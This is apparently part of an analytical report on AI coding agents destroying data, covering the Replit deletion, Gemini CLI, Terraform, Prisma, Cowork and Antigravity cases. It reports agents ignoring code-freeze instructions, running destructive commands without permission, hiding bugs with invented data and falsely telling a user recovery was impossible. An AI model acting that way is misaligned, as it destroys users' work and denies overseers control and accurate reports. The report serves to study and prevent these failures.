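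Someone has to specify which database is involved and what backups exist, and if that information is wrong, the classifier's label will be wrong too. If the backup is a copy made just before the action, the classifier requires confirmation that the copy succeeded and otherwise returns to the higher class. But it doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete. A label can also depend on the state of the project. Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests showed that the draft R1 label for a Git commit was wrong while a merge was pending, at least with the documented method of undoing the commit.

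The classifier assigns R4 to any call it does not recognize. This prevents an unfamiliar deletion tool from running as if it were harmless. It also means an unfamiliar tool for reading weather forecasts starts in the same class as the deletion of a live database, until someone adds the tool to the registry or trusts its maker's hints. By default, the software prompts the user about R2, R3 and R4 calls and leaves R0 and R1 to the harness's existing rules.

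### What the agreement figures measure

Waghmare and Sufi compared their registry of 536 tools from 20 servers with the hints from tool makers, and found comparable hints for 481 of the tools. They translated the hints into classes by assigning R0 to read-only tools and R4 to any other tools that deal with the outside world. Of the remaining tools, they assigned R3 to the destructive ones and R1 to the rest.

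The hints gave a different class from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools (24.5%), higher for 85 and lower for 33. For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether the default policy prompted the user. Ten tools that the registry classed as irreversible had hints marking them as read-only.

The 24.5% measures how often the hints and the registry differ, not how often the hints are wrong, since nobody had established the right answer for each tool. The registry consists of draft judgments that Waghmare and Sufi wrote and checked with AI assistance, so a difference could come from a mistake on either side. Some differences come from the translation alone, which never produces R2, so all 13 R2 tools with comparable hints necessarily counted as differences. The hint and the registry can also agree and both be wrong.

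Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed 150 tools, rating 148 and leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

This figure does not measure accuracy either. For 139 of the 148 tools, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so the review was not independent. At least one proposal was wrong, because the AI had overlooked an option that lets a browser search tool write to a file. The sample was also unrepresentative, because Waghmare and Sufi chose similar numbers of tools from each class. R0 tools make up 62% of the registry but only 34 of the 150 tools in the review, so even a perfect reviewer's match rate would not give the registry's overall accuracy.

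The disagreements do reveal a problem with the definitions. The sample contained all 31 tools that the registry classed as R1, but the review gave that rating to only two tools in total. According to Waghmare and Sufi, some disagreements were about whether to count outsiders who might notice a change, and about who could reverse it. For example, a file edit might automatically send colleagues a notification. The registry's rating depends only on whether someone can restore the file, so a reviewer who also counts the notification will choose a higher class.

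## The Replit database deletion during a code freeze

Replit is a website where people build software by describing it to an agent in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, used it for about nine days in July 2025 to build the executive-contacts app. According to The Stack, the agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Replit hosted both the app and its database. Lemkin described the work on X almost every day.

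Most of what is known about the deletion comes from Lemkin's posts and the screenshots in them. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, when Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day using invented data and false reports to hide bugs. He began posting about the deletion on 18 July. In one post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he said the loss came at the end of the previous day's work, so the deletion may have happened on the 17th.

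The usual figures for the data loss, 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, come from the agent's own messages, and Lemkin's company later repeated them. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. He wrote that this "should never be possible". He did not name the command that deleted the data in that post.

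### What a schema push does

In a screenshot reproduced in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. `npm run` starts a script that the project has defined, so `db:push` could run any command. But the agent also mentioned Drizzle, a database toolkit, so the script probably ran Drizzle's `drizzle-kit push` command.

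That command is a schema push, which changes the live database to match project files that describe the tables and columns it should have. According to Drizzle's current documentation, the command compares those files with the live database's structure, writes SQL to remove the differences, and runs it without first saving it in a file that someone could review.

The result depends on how the files and the live tables differ.

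| Schema files compared with the live tables | What the push does | Effect on existing records |
|---|---|---|
| They match | Nothing | None |
| The files have an extra, optional column | Adds the column | None |
| The files lack a column | Deletes the column | Every value in that column is lost |
| The files lack a table | Deletes the table | Every record in that table is lost |

Suppose an agent is rewriting an app's pages and removes the definition of the "companies" table from the schema files because the new pages no longer use it. The next schema push would delete the live table and every record in it, using the same command that would add an optional column.

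Drizzle's push command can stop and ask for confirmation before deleting existing tables, as it did for a developer whose help request is titled *drizzle-kit push tells me it found data-loss statements*. The `--force` option accepts all such deletions automatically. The published accounts don't show whether Lemkin's script included that option. An agent that can type into the terminal could also have confirmed the deletion itself.

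### Whether the push emptied the database

The agent's own messages count against the many reports that treat the push as the cause. The agent wrote that it ran the push because the database already appeared empty. In another message, it told Lemkin that the system had worked at the last login and that something had since cleared the data. It also wrote that it had thought the push was safe because Drizzle reported "No changes detected".

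If Drizzle did report that, the push had no changes to apply and could not have deleted anything. A push compares the structure of tables, not their records, so emptied tables still match the schema files. Both details are therefore consistent with an earlier command having emptied the database before a harmless push.

*Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from Lemkin's company SaaStr, gives a different account, in which the agent saw empty query results, "panicked" and then ran destructive commands on live data. If so, the records still existed when the agent looked, and its queries came back empty for some other reason. The "No changes detected" message would then have to come from a different run, or the agent made it up. One of the agent's messages refers to "database commands" in the plural, so it may have run others besides the push.

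A test run may also have caused the deletion, though nothing published connects the two. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test, a check of one small part of a program, without deleting a database. Test suites often reset their tables, and Lemkin had been arguing with the agent about a unit test shortly before the loss.

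The public accounts don't include the database's log, which would settle the order of events, so the command that emptied the database is unknown. The claim that it was the push rests on a confession the agent wrote after the loss. That is weak evidence, and some of Lemkin's questions were leading. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed that it had.

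### The freeze was only an instruction

Lemkin's project had a file, `replit.md`, with standing instructions for the agent. According to the screenshots, the file prohibited any more changes without explicit permission. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports a second instruction, to show every proposed change before implementing it. Lemkin had also declared a freeze in the conversation.

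Many accounts add that Lemkin repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but it isn't clear that all eleven warnings were about the freeze. SaaStr's article connects them to unauthorized code changes during freezes. The Register takes the number from a video in which Lemkin also discussed another of the agent's errors, creating a database of 4,000 fictional people. In that video, "not to do this" could refer to the invented records. Either way, the written rule in `replit.md` was explicit.

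None of these instructions changed the agent's access to the database. To enforce the freeze, the harness could have blocked every file edit and every command that changes data, or the agent could have connected through an account that can read records but not write them. Either measure would have stopped a push that the agent proposed during the freeze.

Lemkin wrote on 20 July 2025 that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. SaaStr's article says the same of Replit's architecture and adds that users had no mode for planning without risking changes to live code. Masad's reply did not dispute this. It acknowledged the complaints about the "code freeze" and promised a planning-only mode, which Replit was still building.

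Such modes already existed elsewhere. Anthropic had added a plan mode to Claude Code the month before, according to Tessl, which makes tools for AI coding.

### Applying the three tests

Misclassification probably does not explain the deletion. A harness that labels commands by their text would probably have treated `npm run db:push` as routine, because it contains no word such as "delete" or "drop". To label it correctly, the harness would have had to compare the schema files with the live tables, for instance by using an option in Drizzle's current documentation that prints the planned changes without applying them. But even a correct label might not have prevented the deletion, because neither Lemkin nor Masad described a rule that made Replit's agent stop before a destructive database command, and Lemkin complained publicly that there were no guardrails at all. If Replit did have such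 a rule, misclassification could be part of the explanation.

Toolmakers disagree about how risky a push is. *Stop Your AI Agent Dropping Your Database*, from Drizzle's competitor Prisma, describes forced pushes as development tools that look harmless to an agent. Drizzle's documentation recommends pushes for rapid prototyping, but also reports that dozens of teams use them as their main way of changing production databases. A rule that always labelled a push as destructive would interrupt those teams often, and usually unnecessarily.

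The result of the belief test depends on what emptied the database. If the records were still there and the agent believed the database was empty, the test is positive for the push, because a push to an empty database would have destroyed nothing. If the database was already empty, the agent was right and the push did no damage. The test would then have to examine the earlier command that emptied it. Nobody outside Replit knows what that command was or what the agent believed when it ran it, so the result is "unknown".

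The agent may also have mistaken its target, taking the database for a development copy. According to Replit's announcement, carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, its apps had until then used a single database for development and for live customer data. The messages after the loss refer to "production data", but by then Lemkin had told the agent what it had destroyed, or it had worked that out. Lemkin had certainly misunderstood the arrangement. According to SaaStr's article, the team never thought the preview and development databases would be the same one.

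The fault was in Replit's design rather than in the user's permission settings, because Replit had no built-in way to separate development and live databases and no planning-only mode. Some users had created a second database with an outside provider and asked the agent to connect to it, but only people who already knew about the problem would have used this workaround. Replit gave an agent doing development work full write access to live records, which violated least privilege, the practice of giving an account only the access its task needs.

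Plushcap's *Safe Vibe Coding*, a summary of a Replit blog post from before the incident, lists separate development and production databases among the features Replit was already introducing. Lemkin's app did not yet have them when the agent deleted its database.

### Did the agent simply disregard the instruction?

The agent probably disregarded the freeze. Running a schema push without asking breaks a rule against making changes without permission, even if the push turns out to change nothing. Lemkin had also complained about ignored freezes before the deletion, and the agent broke another one on 20 July. A single false belief about the state of a database would not explain repeated breaches on different days.

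The fourth possibility also requires that the agent had the facts that made the action harmful, which is less clear. The agent said it thought the push was safe. If so, it broke the freeze but did not knowingly delete anyone's records. If not, nothing else in the screenshots shows what it knew. There's also no way to check that the rule was in the model's input at the time. The agent quoted `replit.md` in its confession, but it could have reread the file before writing the confession.

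Lemkin's last request before the command also matters, but The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted the full prompts or the whole sequence of events. Lemkin kept talking to the agent during freezes, and at that time the agent could make changes during any conversation. If the last request was to find out why the data was missing, a model might have treated a repair attempt as part of the job. That would still violate the written rule, but it would reflect a conflict between two instructions rather than a plain refusal to follow one. Screenshots can't show which explanation is correct, which is one reason researchers later reran the incident as a controlled replication.

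Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding the deletion. The fake reports are poor evidence for that, because Lemkin was already complaining about them before he mentioned any lost data. The agent's message that something had cleared the database is more relevant, because it didn't mention the agent's own commands. That could be concealment, but an agent that found the tables empty and had no information about why would write the same thing.

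### The false claim about rollback

After the loss, Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered. The agent falsely answered that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that the agent itself had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, on the next day according to 80 Level, and it worked.

Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, had already described this feature, in which Replit saved each version of an app's code and data as a checkpoint that users could return to. According to Masad, the agent made the claim because it lacked access to the right internal documentation. SFist reports that Replit attributed the claim to "hallucination", the usual term for a model's fluent but false statements. Both explanations can be true, because a model without the documentation can still produce a confident answer.

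The agent made this error after the deletion, so the error didn't contribute to it. But it could easily have made the loss permanent in practice if Lemkin had believed the agent and started again from nothing. Lemkin later told Fortune that the right response, given what he knew about AI tools, would have been to challenge the agent's claim.

### Lemkin's critics

Some commentators blamed Lemkin. The Stack called the affair a social media storm, and considered "production" a grand term for a quickly built pet project. It also criticized Lemkin for accepting the agent's word about rollback instead of checking Replit's quick-start documentation. The blog post flyingpenguin's *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* took the same line, comparing Lemkin to someone who holds down the trigger of a weapon and then complains about the result. ("RTFM" is a rude instruction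 to read the manual.)

The criticism about scale is partly fair. heise online reports that Lemkin described the project as a demo app, although the deleted data was real and about 100 hours of work seemed to be lost with it. The deletion does not appear to have stopped any business from running.

The criticism about the manual is also right, but it applies only to the recovery. Someone who had read the documentation would have restored the data sooner but would not have prevented the loss, because Replit didn't yet offer separation between development and production databases.

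A better objection is that Lemkin gave an agent access to real records without checking which database it was using. In TechTarget's report, Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall argues that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone, and that organizations should enforce the controls professional developers already know. A professional developer would probably have asked about the database on the first day. SaaStr partly concedes the objection in its article, asking "Our fault?" about the shared database.

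Replit was selling to people who weren't professional developers. The Register notes that the company called itself "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager with no coding skills who had built software with it. Customers like that can't be expected to inspect a database configuration, so the default has to be safe. Masad also treated the deletion as Replit's problem when he said that such a thing should never be possible.

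Lemkin drew a similar conclusion to the critics. In a post on 22 July, he warned that anyone who uses AI agents must fully understand what data the agents can touch, "because they will touch it".

### What Replit changed

The most important change was separating the development database from the live one. According to Tessl, this arrived on the Monday after the incident, 21 July. heise online describes it as a beta version that would reach all users and apps automatically within weeks. The separation addresses the design fault that the permission test exposed, and it doesn't depend on what the agent believes or whether it follows instructions. An agent that ignores a freeze can still wipe the development database, but the live records are stored separately.

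The transition was slower and messier than that. In a forum thread called *Development Database?*, a user reported that the database pane had started labeling live data from a published app "Development Database". Another user replied that only the interface had changed so far and that Replit was still working on migrating existing apps. For a while, the label could have led a person or an agent to mistake a live database for a development one. Some older apps still need attention, and Replit's *Create production database when publishing* explains how owners of apps on the earlier database system can create a separate production database.

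For most apps, Replit now lets the agent view live data through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that the agent can't change. The agent can then investigate missing records, as Lemkin's agent claimed to be doing when it ran the push, without write access to the live data.

Masad also announced a simpler way to restore a whole project and a fix that makes the agent search Replit's documentation. Both respond to the false claim about rollback, and they reduce the damage from a deletion without making one less likely. Replit now explicitly lists the database's contents as part of a checkpoint, along with the project's files and the conversation with the agent.

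Replit responded to the unenforced freeze with the planning-only mode, which it announced as Plan mode on 5 September, about seven weeks after the deletion (Replit, 2025). *Plan Mode* described it as a way to work with the agent without changing the app's code or data, and users turned it on with a switch. This addresses the fourth possibility if the harness blocks changes while the switch is on. One user in the forum thread *New agent Build & Plan modes* doubted that it did, but was relying on an answer from the agent, which had already been wrong about Replit's rollback feature in Lemkin's case.

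Even when fully enforced, Plan mode blocks changes only while the user stays in it, so it is not quite a code freeze. A team that wants to fix one page while keeping everything else frozen has to leave the mode. SaaStr raised this objection in an article before the mode existed, predicting that it would help with questions during a freeze but would not truly enforce one.

Replit has since moved away from the switch. The current version of its *Plan vs Build Mode* says that planning no longer needs a separate mode and that users can just ask for a plan. It advises users who want a plan without any implementation to say so explicitly. The page mentions no technical block behind that request, so a user who wants the agent to change nothing may again be relying on an instruction in the chat. The live database is still better protected than it was in July 2025, mainly because the agent can no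 longer write to it.

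## Gemini CLI and other agents that acted on a false picture of the system

A few days after the Replit deletion, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost a folder of files while using Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. The agent's false belief is easier to identify here than in the Replit case. It believed it was moving the files to a new folder, but that folder probably did not exist. Most retellings are much too certain about what then happened to the files.

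### The request and the commands

Gupta described the session in a post called *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Issue 4586 on Gemini CLI's GitHub page concerns the same loss. Readers on the forum Hacker News examined his account closely, and the site frontpage copied their comments and the passages they quoted.

Gupta was working in a test folder called `claude-code-experiments`. He asked the agent to rename that folder "AI CLI experiments" and to move its existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". He did not say where this second folder should be. The comments and quotations give roughly this sequence:

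1. The agent reported that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and announced a different approach.
2. It ran `mkdir` to create "anuraag_xyz project" in the parent folder, which was Gupta's desktop. In a path, `..` stands for the parent folder.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The wildcard `*` stands for every file in the current folder.
4. The files disappeared from the test folder but its subfolders remained, so the agent tried to move those separately.
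5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched, found nothing and told him that his data was lost.

The agent's last message became famous for its apology, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It also contained a guess that the `mkdir` command "likely failed silently". The AI Incident Database entry similarly describes a failed command to create a directory. Like the Replit agent's confession, the guess is weak evidence because it came after the loss. Gupta looked for the folder himself and could not find it, which is better evidence that it was never there.

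### How three files could become one

Gupta's explanation depends on the fact that the Windows `move` command can also rename files. According to tldr's *move*, a short guide to the command, it renames a file when the target is not an existing directory. Suppose that the agent tries to move `notes.txt`, `plan.txt` and `budget.txt` into a folder called "archive", and that Windows overwrites files without a prompt.

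| Command | If the folder "archive" exists | If nothing called "archive" exists |
|---|---|---|
| `move notes.txt ..\archive` | The folder holds `notes.txt` | `notes.txt` becomes a file called "archive" |
| `move plan.txt ..\archive` | The folder holds two files | `plan.txt` takes the name "archive", and the notes are gone |
| `move budget.txt ..\archive` | The folder holds all three files | `budget.txt` takes the name "archive", and the plan is gone too |

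Gupta proposed that Windows had expanded the wildcard into a series of moves like these, so that each file overwrote the one before, leaving only the last. A news report quoted by the AI Incident Database presents this as what happened. Slashdot repeats it, attributing it to Gupta's post.

### Whether Windows behaves that way

The explanation is correct only if a wildcard move acts like a series of separate moves and Windows overwrites files without asking. The documentation and the readers' tests suggest that neither is normal behavior.

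Gupta cited Microsoft's page on `move`, but several readers pointed out that the page does not describe a missing destination. According to the page, the command prompts by default before it replaces an existing file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of saved commands). The `/y` option also turns off the prompt, and a setting on the user's computer can do the same. One reader tried the command and got the prompt. Another suggested that Gemini CLI might run its commands through a batch script, which would explain the missing prompt, but offered no evidence.

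The wildcard is a bigger problem. The same reader wrote that Windows refuses a wildcard move to a missing folder with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another reader insisted that Windows creates the folder and moves the files into it. They can't both be right about the same shell, but no files would be destroyed in either case.

Windows also has a second shell, PowerShell, where `move` is another name for the `Move-Item` command. Microsoft's documentation page *Move-Item* covers almost exactly this situation, moving several files one after another to a folder that does not exist. The first file takes the folder's name, and PowerShell then displays an error because a file of that name already exists.

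| Shell and command, with no folder at the destination | Result | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Command Prompt, a separate command for each file | The first file takes the destination's name, and later ones prompt before overwriting it | All but the last, if something suppresses the prompt or accepts it each time |
| Windows Command Prompt, one wildcard command | An error or a new folder, depending on which reader is right | None |
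| PowerShell, several files | The first file takes the destination's name, then an error | None |
| Linux `mv`, several files in one command | An error, in a reader's test | None |

The details of the session also fit the theory badly. An error would have left the files in the test folder, but they disappeared from it. Repeated overwriting would have left one file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, but a reader who checked the command output found no such file or folder there. The common claim that all but one file was lost therefore seems to come from the theory, not from anyone finding the remaining file.

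Some readers suspected that Gemini CLI's own restrictions had blocked `mkdir` from creating a folder outside the project folder, because the agent kept telling Gupta that it could work only inside the project folder. That might explain the missing folder, but the reader who developed this idea could not explain where the files had gone.

Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and that AI had helped him analyze the incident and write the technical explanation. He asked experts to correct it. Google could have confirmed or corrected the explanation, but according to Slashdot, it had not answered Mashable's request for comment when Mashable published its report.

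The agent acted as though the folder existed, and Gupta's files disappeared. No one has confirmed whether `mkdir` returned an error, which shell ran the commands, how the files were lost or whether one of them survived.

### The result that nobody checked

A command normally returns an exit code as well as any printed output. The code is a number, and zero means success. `mkdir` prints nothing when it succeeds, so an agent that receives only the printed text has to infer success from the lack of output.

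Gupta suggested that the many error codes `mkdir` can return might have confused the agent. A reader replied that programs usually only check whether the code is zero. But the model can use the code only if the harness passes it on. Another reader on frontpage had seen coding tools that did not detect whether a terminal command had failed, and others that cut the output so short that it was useless. The harness's log would show whether Gemini CLI did either of these. If it did, the harness was partly at fault, but if the model received a clear error and carried on, the fault was in how the model used the error.

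Whatever the true explanation for the lost files is, one more command would have exposed the mistake. Every later step relied on `mkdir` having created the folder. The agent could have checked this before moving anything by running `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which lists a folder's contents without changing anything on the disk. An empty folder would have confirmed that `mkdir` had worked, and an error would have shown that it hadn't.

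The agent had another chance to catch the problem after the first move, when it found the subfolders still in place. This was normal because, as a reader noted, `move *` moves only the files at the top level. The agent treated it as unexpected and ran more moves. If it had listed the destination at that point, it would have found the problem before it touched the subfolders.

Ending the destination with a backslash makes `move` treat it as a folder, so the command itself checks that the folder exists. When a reader tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported that it could not find the path and moved no files. This protects the user even when the agent doesn't suspect a problem. But, as the reader added, nobody can be sure that a model will type the backslash. A harness could require it whenever a command moves several files.

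It makes sense for agents to check that a command worked before running another that would do damage if the first had failed, such as moving files into a folder they just created or deleting originals after copying them. Checking after every command would make agents slow, and most checks would find nothing.

Gupta ended his post by saying he was ready to pay for Claude instead. Readers replied with their own stories about Claude. One had given it a to-do list, and it started on an item that was already checked off, first deleting the finished files. When asked, it explained that it had thought the task still needed doing. Another reported that Claude deleted an entire source file when it meant to remove one unused function, then noticed and restored it. These anecdotes show that the problem isn't limited to Google's product, though they don't show which product is safer.

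### Why "move" looks harmless, and what Gupta approved

`move` is one of the safer commands an agent can run when the destination folder exists and is empty. Every file keeps its name and contents, and a second command can move them all back. But if a file with the destination's name already exists, the command can destroy data. As with `rm -rf build/*`, a label based only on the command's text can't distinguish the two cases.

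The harness could check the destination before classifying a move. For instance, it could treat the move as routine if the destination is an existing folder that contains no files with the same names, and as a possible overwrite otherwise. Under that rule, Gupta's command would have counted as a possible overwrite, even though its wording looked safe.

His request authorized the agent to move the files. The public accounts don't establish whether Gemini CLI also asked him to approve individual commands or, if it did, how he answered. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the command matched his request and did not show that the folder was missing.

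Some readers asked why Gupta had not used Gemini CLI's optional sandbox. Another reader objected that a sandbox alone would not have prevented the loss, because the files vanished from inside the project folder. A strict ban on changes outside that folder might have stopped the move, depending on how the files were lost. It would also have blocked the agent from creating the new folder outside the project folder.

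The belief test is therefore positive, assuming the folder was missing. If it had existed, the files would have ended up where Gupta wanted them. The classification and permission tests are "unknown" because they depend on settings and prompts that the accounts do not establish.

### Three other false beliefs

In three cases from 2026, agents made different mistakes about the system. Each agent apparently ran the command it intended, unlike in the deletions where the path was wrong.

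| Case | What the false belief was about | What was true | A check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Whether a folder existed | It probably did not | List the folder |
| DataTalks.Club | Which resources a file listed | It listed the live system | Print what the command would delete |
| Claude Opus 5 | Whether a database was disposable | It was the live one | Compare its address with the live one |
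| Claude Cowork | Whether copied files were complete | They were empty placeholders | Open the copies |

#### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. His post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in his newsletter alexeyondata, describes how he lost its production database. His courses ran on Amazon's cloud, and he managed the servers and database with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources based on written descriptions. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed there, so its effect depends on a file that the command doesn't name.

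On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He added it to the course platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised keeping the two separate. He had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and canceled the process, but it had already created some duplicates.

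Grigorev asked Claude to identify the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, but Grigorev didn't notice the replacement. Claude then said it would use `terraform destroy` because that would be cleaner than deleting the resources individually.

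Because the command ran with the old state file, it deleted the course platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of student submissions. The plan would have been reasonable with the newer state file.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which lacked the state file. That explains the duplicates but not the deletion, which required the old state file to be restored. Kaya and colleagues call this file "stale", but it listed the live system correctly. The mistake was to assume that it listed the duplicates.

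Grigorev made the same mistake as the agent. He read its proposal, thought it logical and let it continue. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. If an approval prompt had shown only `terraform destroy`, he would have been deciding on a command he already believed was safe. A list of the resources to be deleted would have been much more useful, since it would have included the production database. Grigorev now has Claude prepare only a plan, which he reviews before running the commands himself.

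The belief test is positive on his account, but Claude itself replaced the state file, so it may have had information showing that the old file described the live system. If that information was in its input when it ran the command, it had both the facts and an instruction to delete only duplicates, and this would be an example of the fourth possibility. The post does not include enough of the transcript to tell.

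#### Claude Opus 5 and the disposable database

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes a Claude Opus 5 agent that was repairing the database schema of a developer's personal project in July 2026. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma uses a shadow database, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

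The agent may have mistaken the live database's address for a test database's, as the agents in Kaya and colleagues' trials did when they emptied production with a command meant for staging. Or it may have known that the address was live but not that the command would empty the database, since "diff" normally refers to a comparison that changes nothing.

The belief test separates these cases. If the agent mistook the address, the test is positive. If it misunderstood the command, it had an accurate picture of the computer and *E(a, s′)* was already harmful, so the test is negative even though the agent expected no harm. A correct label would be the better remedy in that case. A harness could treat this command as destructive whenever the address for the shadow database matches the live one, without working out what the agent believed.

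The public summaries rely on the developer's Reddit post and don't show which mistake it was. The developer had given the agent access to the production database, so the permission settings deserve attention too.

#### Claude Cowork and the empty copies

The third case, issue 32637 on Claude Code's GitHub page, concerns Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant that works on folders a user shares with it. The agent reportedly copied files from Apple's iCloud storage and then deleted the originals. But the files it copied were placeholders for files the Mac had not yet downloaded, so the copies had no contents.

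Listing the files at the destination would have helped Gupta, but it would not have revealed the problem here, because every original had a copy with the expected name. The agent could have discovered it only by opening the copies or comparing their contents with the originals before deleting anything.

People have lost files in much the same way without an agent. IBTimes UK's *Apple iCloud Drive bug permanently deletes files without warning* describes users who set up a new Mac and dragged files out of iCloud Drive before the computer had downloaded them. Only the placeholders moved, and the original files were lost. In the Cowork case, though, copying and deleting were separate steps, so the agent had time to check before deleting.

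### A human on the wrong server

Experienced engineers also cause accidents when they are mistaken about a command's target. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes one such accident at the company, which hosts software projects. Its standby database had fallen too far behind the main one, and engineers were trying to refill it. The copying program hung without useful output. One engineer suspected leftover files were the cause and decided to wipe the standby's data directory, but ran the command on the main server. The servers' names, db1 and db2, differed by one digit. The engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 gigabytes.

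The wipe would probably have been pointless even on the right server. Another engineer later explained that the copying program normally waits without printing anything until the main server starts to send data. Like Gemini CLI, the first engineer had to guess what a command was doing without any output, but took the silence to mean failure rather than success.

GitLab decided to make it more obvious which server an engineer was using, in part by changing the text that the terminal shows before each command. It preferred this to blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer `rm` would prevent only one of many ways to lose data. A coding agent would not see that text if its harness returned only a command's output, so the harness would have to add the name of the server or database to each result.

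## Deletion commands that named the wrong path

The GitLab engineer typed the intended command on the wrong server. In other deletions, the agent was working in the right place and meant to delete something small, such as a cache folder, but its command named a whole drive or home directory.

The agent may have had an accurate picture of the computer in these cases. It had identified the folder to remove, and that folder existed, but the path in the command led somewhere else. The belief test is then negative, because a command that empties drive D: would do the same harm if the computer were exactly as the agent believed. These cases still differ from the fourth possibility, in which the agent has the facts and a rule against the action but acts anyway, because here the agent wrote the wrong path by mistake. More information about the computer would not have prevented the mistake, but comparing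 the written path with the intended one could have.

### How the shell rewrites a path

A shell rewrites parts of a command before running it, so the path in the text and the path that `rm` receives can differ. Suppose the developer keeps the current project in `/home/ana/shop` and an old copy in `/home/ana/shop old`. The agent has to empty the old copy's cache. It stores the path `/home/ana/shop old/cache` in a variable, a name that the shell replaces with a stored value, and then runs `rm -rf $DIR/*`. In bash, the usual shell on Linux, this happens:

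1. The shell replaces `$DIR` with its value, which gives `/home/ana/shop old/cache/*`.
2. The variable has no quotation marks around it, so the shell splits the result at the space into `/home/ana/shop` and `old/cache/*`.
3. The shell looks for files that match the second piece and finds none.
4. `rm` deletes `/home/ana/shop`, the current project, and prints nothing because of the force option.

Quotation marks prevent the split, and `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties the right folder. But if the agent misspelled the variable's name when setting it, `$DIR` is empty and the path becomes `/*`, which matches everything in the root directory. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends `"${DIR:?}"/*`, which makes the shell stop with an error when the variable is empty. This mistake counts as a false belief because the command would have worked if `DIR` had held the value the agent expected.

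The shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a path with the user's home directory. Inside quotation marks, `~` is an ordinary character, so a folder can be named "~". Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a report from 28 November 2025, issue 12637 on Claude Code's GitHub page, in which Claude Code had created a folder with that name by mistake. Claude Code later identified the folder correctly and was right that nobody needed it, but it tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, and the shell replaced the tilde with the user's home directory. The command `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the folder safely.

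People make this mistake too. Hansen, in *Becoming Homeless*, recalls accidentally making a folder named "~" at work and typing `rm -r ~` to delete it. Because the command lacked the force option, `rm` prompted for confirmation before deleting a write-protected file, which alerted Hansen. By then the command had deleted the visible files in the home directory, but there was a weekly backup.

Commands that pass through two shells are even harder to write correctly, because each shell has its own rules for quotation marks. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a PowerShell script that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex wrote to remove folders of temporary Python files. The script passed its deletion command to the older Windows shell, `cmd`, and put a backslash before each quotation mark to escape it. `cmd` does not use backslashes to escape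 quotation marks, so the path became a single `\`, the root of the current drive, and the script deleted the contents of the user's F: drive.

A path can also lead out of a folder without being rewritten. In tamnd's Hacker News discussion *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one user reported that Claude Code would work on a path like `D/../../../../etc/passwd` while supposedly keeping to folder D. Each `..` moves up one level, so the path starts in the permitted folder and ends at a system file.

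An agent can check for some of these mistakes by putting `echo` in front of a command, which makes the shell print the rewritten command instead of running it. The printed line would reveal a home directory or a list of system folders, but not where a link leads. The split in the first example would also be easy to miss, because a space between two paths looks the same as a space inside one path. The only clue would be the leftover `*`, which the shell would have replaced with file names if it had found the cache.

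### Google Antigravity and drive D:

The user in the Antigravity case, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece, asked to be called Tassos M in The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). Tassos M was building a program to rate photos and sort them into folders. According to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*, the app's server needed a restart, which required clearing its cache. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`.

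Antigravity was in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and the recovery program Recuva could not restore the user's media, according to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*. Most of the lost files had copies on another drive.

The loss itself is fairly well documented for a case of this kind. Tassos M published an 11-minute video showing the agent's console and answered The Register's questions. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating.

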